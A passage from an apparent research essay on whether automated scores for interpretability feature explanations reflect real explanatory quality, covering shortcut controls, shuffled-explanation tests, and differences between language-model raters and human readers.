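Chen proposes two controls for any automated score. The first is to report the best score that a rule can get on the same items without the explanation. This is like the hypothesis-only classifier for SNLI, which showed how many questions a model could answer without reading the premise. The second is to shuffle the explanations, so that the rater judges each feature by another feature's description. A score counts as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule and shuffling brings it down to that rule's level or lower.

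By this standard, the stored fuzzing scores are not evidence that the explanations are good. The explanations may still be good, and the raters may have read the passages instead of using the marks. To test whether the raters used the marks, Chen searched 50 of the features for passages where the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer, and found only 16 for each of three language models. Eleven were activating passages without a mark on the ninth token, and the models accepted 9 or 10 of them. The other five were non-activating passages with a mark on that token, and the models rejected all of them. This is little sign that the models relied on the ninth token, though 16 passages are too few to rule it out. It is still unknown whether they used the number of marks. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where counting marks worked well, but those may just be features that respond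 very clearly to a few words.

A model trained on such data learns the shortcut. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, given the feature's explanation. It scored 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model trained without explanations scored 0.438, which is 83% as high. When Chen tested the first model on passages cut at random points, so that the strongest token could be anywhere, its score fell to 0.193.

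Language models can use the explanations on these cleaner passages, though their correlations in a simulation test were modest. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, reached a correlation of 0.331 over 49 features with the correct explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reached 0.194 with the correct explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The best rule based only on a token's position reached 0.015.

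Many researchers use automated scores only to compare features, and those comparisons can still hold if a shortcut raises every score by a similar amount. Chen tested this with Jev on the same 49 features. Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the cleaner ones, which were also longer and contained a different mix of examples. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732. Under criteria Chen had fixed in advance, the test didn't show that the shortcut had reordered the features, though Chen points out that this doesn't rule out reordering. The test used one rater and one autoencoder, and nobody knows whether it would have detected a partial reordering.

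### Explanations for models and for people

If a language model beat every shortcut, that would show that it can use an explanation, but a person might still be unable to use it. For example, a language model could give the description "muskellunge" a high score, although most crowd workers don't know the fish.

Long explanations create a similar gap between language models and people. The subnetworks that Lasy and colleagues studied often handle unrelated kinds of text, all of which an explanation has to list. One subnetwork receives both instructions in the programming language C and the names of herbs and spices. When they based each explanation on 45 features instead of 25, it grew by about 90 tokens and its score rose by about 0.03. A language model can compare a passage with every item listed, but people may gain nothing from the extra items, or do worse, as crowd workers did after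 reading the long rule for winning the Island Game. Lasy and colleagues stopped at 45 features partly to keep the explanations readable, but they didn't test how length affects human readers.

A machine rater may also favour the wrong kind of explanation. Bouchacourt and Brison gave their rater, a small medical language model, either a written description of a feature or some of the texts that activate it most. Its predictions correlated with the truth at 0.44 when it used descriptions and 0.31 when it used the texts. A researcher who went by these scores would stop showing examples. But people learned a great deal from examples alone in the experiments with image networks. The clinicians in Bouchacourt and Brison's study saw only descriptions, so we don't know which they would have found more useful.

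One reply is that people may increasingly study models through other models. An auditor who wants to know whether any of 131,072 features respond to flattery might ask an AI assistant to search the feature descriptions and report what it finds. She will never read most of the descriptions, so for this search it matters only whether the assistant can use them, which is what an automated score measures.

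The auditor still has to draw her own conclusions about the model from the assistant's report, and the automated score doesn't measure that step. Researchers could test that step by extending Chen's control to people. Some auditors would work with an assistant that has the real descriptions and others with one that has shuffled descriptions, without knowing which they had, and all would then predict the model's outputs on new inputs. If both groups did equally well, the descriptions would not be helping the auditors, even if the descriptions had high automated scores.
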